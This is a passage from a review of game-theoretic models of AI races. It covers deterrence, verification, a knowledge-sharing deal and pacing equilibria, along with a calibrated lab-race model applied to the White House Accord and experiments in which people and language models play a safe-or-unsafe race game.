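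Fearon's essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) bears on how much a state would gain by winning the race. He argues that AGI is unlikely to end nuclear deterrence. To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker would need thousands of steps to go right in an operation it could never rehearse. Better missile defences would also lead states to find other ways to deliver their weapons. North Korea has a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion by far richer countries.

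If the loser of an AI race keeps this protection, the winner's advantage is smaller. In the example with equal rivals, halving W lowers the value of C at which the stag hunt begins from 1.6 to 0.3. The commitment problem should also be milder, because a state with nuclear weapons keeps some bargaining power after it falls behind.

Katzke and Futerman assume the opposite, that superintelligence would defeat nuclear deterrence, but reach a similar conclusion. States act on what they believe, however, and Karl Mueller points out in the same collection as Fearon that leaders who feared a disarming strike might attack first, even if the strike was technically impossible.

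### Checking that the other side complies

Assurance and punishment both require each side to see what the other is doing. Inspectors need enough access to detect cheating, but too much may expose military secrets. Katzke and Futerman draw on two papers about this tradeoff, one by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman and one by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. Vaynman and Volpe argue that arms control works best when inspectors can easily tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones and the technology is not integrated into the rest of the economy and the armed forces.

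AI does badly on both counts. In their essay for Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe put AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. They propose that leading states and companies instead form a cartel to enforce standards, such as watermarks or separate hardware, that would make military AI systems recognizable. Companies would have commercial reasons to join, including access to government contracts.

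Katzke and Futerman agree that a treaty covering all AI is unlikely to succeed, but they are more hopeful about one limited to superintelligence. With current methods, building superintelligence would require enormous data centres that other states could observe from outside, and no economy yet depends on it. Superintelligence would be hard to separate from other AI if it grew out of the systems that companies already sell. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that monitoring would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or needed much less computing power.

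### Trading knowledge for restraint

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft, describes a deal that could avoid the commitment problem. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology while they promise not to build nuclear weapons.

In the model, two states accumulate AI discoveries, and the gap is how many more the leader has than the laggard. Any new discovery may be transformative AI, which ends the race. Research can also cause accidents that harm both states. Under the deal, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap stays the same. If either state breaks the deal, both go back to acting in their own interest, which usually means racing.

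Regular cash payments wouldn't work as well as sharing knowledge. The leader would keep pulling ahead until the laggard was no longer a threat, and would then stop paying. If the leader paid everything at the start, the laggard could take the money and race anyway. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to rejoin the race, so the leader has a continuing reason to comply.

The deal holds only for certain gaps between the leader and the laggard. In one example, transformative AI is worth 1 per period to the winner and -4 to the loser, and the deal works only when the gap is exactly 2. With a gap of 1, the laggard prefers to try to overtake. With a gap of 3 or more, the leader is confident enough of winning that it would rather keep its discoveries. Other payoffs allow a wider range of gaps. If ordinary discoveries are valuable enough, the deal fails at every gap, because both sides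 have too much to gain from their own research. If they are worth little, any sufficiently large gap prevents a race, sometimes without a deal, because a distant laggard no longer finds research worthwhile.

This arrangement doesn't stop transformative AI. The leader continues alone and is sure to develop it first, while the laggard gives up the race in return for knowledge and fewer accidents. The arrangement therefore suits a world where the main danger comes from duplicated, hurried research better than one where the main danger is the final technology.

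Extensions of the model show that the deal can survive even when either side can't fully observe the other. In practice, the two sides would also have to agree on what counts as one unit of knowledge, and Stafford and Trager suggest that the leader could hand over all its research up to a certain date. They note that only nine of the about 40 countries capable of building nuclear weapons have done so, but they also credit alliances for part of that restraint.

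### Pacing over time

Pacing means slowing or pausing capability development so that safety work can keep up. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (September 2026), the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh ask when two profit-seeking firms would do this without a government forcing them to.

Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full racing) and can change it at any time. A safety threshold rises at a constant speed g, which is less than 1. While the more capable firm is above the threshold, a disaster can strike that would permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard is the rate at which disaster strikes per unit of time, given that it has not struck yet. A constant hazard of 0.8, for example, gives a 55 percent chance of disaster within one unit of time.

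Before a disaster, a firm's profits grow at a rate of α for each unit of its own capability and shrink at a smaller rate β for each unit of its rival's. With a constant hazard λ above the threshold, there are three regions:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint pacing is not.
- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
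- If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and unconditional racing is not.

The lower cutoff is the extra profit growth two firms get from both racing instead of both pacing. The upper cutoff is the growth a leading firm gives up if it slows down while its rival keeps racing.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Suppose the firms discount future profits at a rate of 3 and start level with each other on the safety threshold. At a hazard of 0.8, joint pacing is worth 0.40 to each firm and joint racing 0.36, measured against current profits. This is a stag hunt over time, since both firms prefer joint pacing but neither wants to slow down if its rival will race regardless. Below a hazard of 0.5, joint racing earns the firms more than joint pacing, so they aren't trapped. The public might still be worse off, since the firms count only their own lost profits.

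Faster safety progress makes pacing easier, because firms give up less speed to stay safe. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 0.2 and 0.4, and a hazard of 0.8 is high enough to rule out unconditional racing.

Firms can also wait too long to pause. Capabilities already above the threshold remain dangerous until safety catches up. In the example with g = 0.5 and a hazard of 0.8, two evenly matched firms pause only if safety can catch up within about a tenth of a time unit. If it would take longer, both earn more by continuing to race.

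In the model, a lead brings a firm higher profits but never lets it end the contest, so the temptation to cheat doesn't grow the way it does in Abraham and colleagues' model when AGI is close.

Hidden capabilities make pacing harder. Fudenberg and Koh add a lag between when a firm develops a model internally and when it deploys it. The rival first sees the model at deployment, so the firm can race in secret during the lag while the rival keeps pacing. By the time the rival responds, the cheater has a lead that the rival can't close by racing at the same speed.

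In the region where both outcomes are possible, pacing therefore lasts only if the lag is short enough. In the example with g = 0.5, pacing can last with a lag of up to 0.09 time units at a hazard of 0.6, 0.35 at 0.8 and 0.61 at 0.9. When the hazard is above 1, pacing can last with any lag. So firms that want to pace can gain by revealing their internal progress before deployment. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that they could do this through an outside evaluator working inside the firms, such as METR, which assesses the risks of advanced AI models.

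## How realistic the models are and what policy can take from them

Every model of an AI race makes simplifying assumptions. The policy advice usually still holds if dropping an assumption only changes the size of an effect, but following the advice could do harm if dropping the assumption reverses the effect's direction.

### Objections and replies

Most of the models contain one kind of competitor, either firms or states. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two simultaneous races, one between a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. Studying one incentive at a time can help, as long as a policy aimed at one race doesn't affect the other. A rule that slowed American companies might also affect the race between the superpowers.

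Suppose the United States leads China by 0.3 in the first model, enmity is 0.5, and capabilities are public. The formula s = Δ/e gives the leader a safety level of 0.6. If a domestic rule cut the country's lead by 0.2, to 0.1, its safety level would fall to 0.2 and the disaster risk would rise from 40 to 80 percent, so this objection can reverse a result.

Another objection is that the winner may not gain a lasting advantage. Fearon argues that nuclear deterrence would survive, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) mentions that spies could steal the winner's technology. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian Institute for International Affairs (oiip), takes the opposite view, describing AI as "genuinely first-past-the-post" for the United States and China.

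The models can represent either view, because a smaller advantage for the winner means lower enmity. In the first model, lower enmity changes only the size of the risk. In models where states choose between pausing and racing, it can also turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt.

War is harder to include, and most race models leave it out, even though Mueller warned that fear of a disarming strike could start one. Root (2026) includes it in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. He starts with a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China sabotage each other, and finds that new weapons, repeated play and preemptive strikes all make the rivalry worse. Cooperation becomes possible once the model includes growing existential risks. In Abraham and colleagues' model, by contrast, repeated play can support restraint because each side can punish cheating.

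Safety work may also improve performance. An AI system that reliably follows instructions is both safer and more useful, for example. Suppose precautions win back a share b of the speed they cost. If no team knows any team's capability, the first model's formula becomes

s = μ/((1 − b)en).

With five teams, e = 1 and μ = 2, increasing b from 0 to 0.5 raises the safety level from 0.4 to 0.8 and cuts the disaster risk from 60 to 20 percent. If b is 1 or more, precautions don't slow a team down, so every team takes all of them and the race to the bottom disappears. A natural reply is that developers will take precautions that don't slow them down anyway, so the models apply only to the precautions that do. The direction of the results then stays the same, but competition may account for less of the total danger.

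*A Theory of International AI Coordination* raises a different problem. It treats the benefits and harms that two states perceive as determining which game they play and whether they are likely to cooperate. Equilibrium models allow for this, since players act on their beliefs, but the consequences of their actions depend on the facts.

Roussel and colleagues' example with equal rivals shows how much misjudging the cost of disaster can matter. If both states put that cost at 1, both race, and each expects a payoff of 0.28. If the real cost is 4, racing is worth −0.18 to each, while a joint pause would have been worth 0.50. One mistaken state is enough to cause this outcome, because a rival that knows the real cost still loses less by racing too than by pausing alone. Better evidence about the danger could therefore lead states to pause where penalties would otherwise be needed.

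The last objection is that describing AI as a race could help to create one. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* cites a 2018 paper by Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, among works warning that race rhetoric and competition may undermine cooperation. Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* similarly argues that aims such as privacy and freedom from bias matter less if winning is paramount. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* describes the renaming of AI "safety" bodies as "security" bodies as a similar shift from managing a shared risk to seeking an advantage.

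Game theory supports this worry if the race is a stag hunt. In Roussel and colleagues' example with a disaster cost of 4, a state does better to pause if it thinks its rival is at least 30 percent likely to do the same. Rhetoric that lowered its estimate from 40 to 20 percent would make it race, even though the payoffs hadn't changed. In a prisoner's dilemma, it would race whatever its estimate. But the evidence here concerns political language and doesn't show that mathematical models have had this effect. Models that identify a stag hunt may help by giving each side a reason to expect restraint.

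### A calibrated race and the White House Accord

Calibration means choosing a model's numbers so that it reproduces stated facts or assumptions. Gan calibrates a model of a race between three AI labs during a "takeoff period". This period starts with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses a fixed share of its computing power to use for making AI more capable. Slower research gives safety knowledge more time to build up, but people also live with dangerous systems for longer.

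In the main scenario, racing labs spend half their computing power on this research. They finish in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximized the labs' joint payoff would cut that share to 0.06 percent. The labs would then finish in 69 months, with a 6 percent chance of catastrophe.

The gap arises because a lab that delays alone gives up some of its chance of winning the commercial prize and removes only part of the hazard. Finishing a month sooner raises a lab's expected payoff by 0.25 percent because the reward arrives earlier, and by another 2.5 percent because the lab is more likely to win the prize. Delaying alone removes only a third of the hazard that all three labs would remove by delaying together, so a lab accepts another month of delay only if a joint delay would cut the total hazard over the period by at least 3 × 2.75 = 8.25 percentage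 points. Under a common rule, some lab wins the prize whatever the speed, so the industry loses only the 0.25 percent from the later reward and accepts the extra month if it cuts the hazard by at least 0.25 points.

Several of the main inputs are judgments. The 18 months, the 75 percent and the three companies come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The same example includes the estimate that strict outside safety review would cut the 75 percent to 40 percent. The group's published forecasts for the length of this period have medians of 9 to 18 months, but their 90th percentiles range from 3.6 to 15.5 years. Gan also assumes that labs race with half their computing power and that the prize makes up half of the industry's final value.

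Gan then sets how strongly the prize depends on speed so that racing labs choose exactly the assumed research share. At the fitted value, a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. Because of this fit, the 18-month race is an input to the model and can't count as a prediction. The 69-month figure doesn't depend on the fit, but it does depend on the assumed danger and on how quickly safety research reduces it.

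The race's outcome depends heavily on the fitted number for how sensitive the prize is to speed. If the prize were half as sensitive, racing labs would spend 8 percent of their computing power on research and finish in 29 months, with a 49 percent chance of catastrophe. If it were twice as sensitive, they would spend 95 percent and finish in under 15 months, with an 81 percent chance.

In some scenarios no value fits. If the takeoff period at full speed is shorter than about 13 months, the danger is concentrated in so little time that getting through it quickly greatly reduces exposure. A lab whose rivals spent half their computing power on research would then do better by nearly stopping or by going as fast as possible. No value fits either if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 percent, because labs would then go faster than Gan assumes even without a prize.

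That second limit matters because the median risk estimate in surveys of AI researchers is 5 to 10 percent. Gan acknowledges this but replies that the risk in a full-speed takeoff should be higher than the overall risk. The fit works at a risk of 25 percent, but a common rule then lowers the chance of catastrophe by only 21 percentage points, compared with 69 in the main scenario.

The direction of the result is more robust than its size. When Gan keeps the prize's sensitivity fixed and varies the full-speed takeoff period from 9 to 36 months, labs always race much faster than they would under a common rule.

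Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the President and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29, 2026. The Accord calls for each company to have internal controls on its models, an internal team to check them, an independent outside auditor and an independent board committee. It is voluntary, has no penalties and sets no limit on speed. Gan concludes that it won't slow the race, because each lab would still gain as much from speeding up as it would without the Accord.

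This conclusion hardly depends on the fitted numbers. It depends on the fact that the Accord has no provision on speed and on the assumption that each lab picks a research share and keeps it. Audits could still reduce the danger by increasing safety work. If every lab raised safety's share of computing power from 5 to 25 percent, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 percent, even though the labs would race faster. If the labs also followed a common rule, it would fall to 4 percent.

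Gan doesn't model any direct effect auditors might have on development speed, such as persuading a company to delay a dangerous system. Labs in the model also can't respond to each other over time, as they do in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where revealing internal progress can help pacing last. But the Accord doesn't require companies to publish their audit results, so it may not provide much of the benefit of revealing progress.

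In Gan's model, labs would also slow to the pace they would keep under a common rule if they all published every capability finding immediately. No lab could then get ahead, and each lab's research would speed up the whole industry. But foreign labs, which the model leaves out, could read the findings too.

### How people and language models play the race

Equilibrium models assume that players work out their best choices, while evolutionary race models assume that they copy strategies that earn more, with some random changes. *To Regulate or Not* (2020), by The Anh Han and colleagues, develops an evolutionary model. In the *Falling Behind* experiment, Elias Fernández Domingos and Han had people play a related game and compared their choices with a small evolutionary model.

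The experiment was completed online by 340 people in pairs, each playing a company. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. Players earned 1 unit each if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The game lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, and players didn't know when it would end.

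The player with the most steps won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. A winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

These rules reward small violations. In a nine-round race, two players who always choose Safe earn 59 units each. If one of them chooses Unsafe just once, that player wins outright and can expect to earn about 103 units if the maximum risk is 60 percent, or 99 if it is 90 percent.

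This may help explain why players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, contrary to the prediction Fernández Domingos and Han registered in advance. From the second round on, both groups chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent when the maximum risk was 10 percent. Players' appetite for risk in a separate gambling task didn't predict their choices.

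The other findings come from analyses the researchers had not planned. The clearest is that players responded to their opponents. In the fullest analyses, an opponent's Unsafe choice nearly doubled the odds that a player who had just chosen Safe would choose Unsafe next.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. After rounds in which both players chose Safe, being one step further behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it lost significance when the analysis left out players' first-round choices (p = 0.113). Players who had just chosen Unsafe, by contrast, were estimated to be more likely to choose it again when they were ahead. The experiment therefore gives only slight support to Stafford and colleagues' result about reckless laggards.

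The evolutionary model has four strategies: always Safe, always Unsafe, and two that copy the opponent's last move after starting with Safe or Unsafe. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model, at its main settings, predicts 99, 98 and 2 percent Unsafe play at the three risk levels, while people's choices varied far less between levels. The model fits those choices better when its players only slightly favour strategies with higher payoffs and often switch strategies at random, so the fit is weak evidence that people played strategically.

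Pham and colleagues also had seven language models play the game. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time, while the models' rates ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. People also varied more among themselves than most of the models did. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano was more likely to choose Unsafe when it was in last place, but the pattern reversed when the prompt described its company's executive as fond of risk.

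A model's choice may not show that it understands the game. When Pham and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model outside the group of seven, it recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 percent.

Games like this can show that players react more to a rival's choices than to a stated risk, which is useful evidence against models that assume players calculate perfectly. They can't show how a laboratory or a government would treat a risk of catastrophe. Players could lose only a few pounds, a setback hurt only the winner, and the rules made unsafe work faster than safe work. Laboratories and governments also have boards, advisers and more time to decide. Organizations may also react more to rivals than to a stated risk, but there is no reason to expect the same percentages.

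### Opposite advice from the same games

Writers on policy use the same few games to reach opposite conclusions. Capri (2026), in *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?*, describes military AI as a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries would be safer if they held back but each speeds up because it fears the other. According to *The Selfish Moratorium*, critics of a pause use this game to argue that pausing means falling behind. The essay replies that a pause can serve a state's own interests under some conditions. In Fortune, Boris Babic and Brian Wong (2026) use the stag hunt to argue for cooperation between the United States and China.

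Writing for Just Security, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state. That depends on the payoffs. In Roussel and colleagues' example with equal rivals, joint restraint is stable only if the loss from a disaster is more than about 1.6 times the value of a safe win.

Even then, a state may need to know that its rival is holding back. Wagman (2026) states this condition in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* and proposes shared warning signs and enforceable brakes that don't require trust. The case for restraint therefore relies heavily on outsiders being able to verify and audit limits on AI development, as Martin and Kelly (2026) claim they can in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*.

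According to an essay in Lawfare, a truce makes more sense the closer a race is. This fits the first model, in which close races are the most dangerous, but Stafford and colleagues found cases in which an unequal race is more dangerous.

Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, also wants a deal to slow down, but thinks the United States must be ready to threaten China with "throttling" to get one, because China won't accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. In Stafford and Trager's model, a laggard does accept permanent second place in return for knowledge, but it cares only about the payoffs the model gives it, so the result can't establish whether China would accept.

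These works advise governments, but none documents a case in which a race model changed a decision. Gan's analysis of the Accord appeared after the companies had signed it. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI, but Rendall and colleagues cite this as evidence of a race narrative, which can spread without any formal model.
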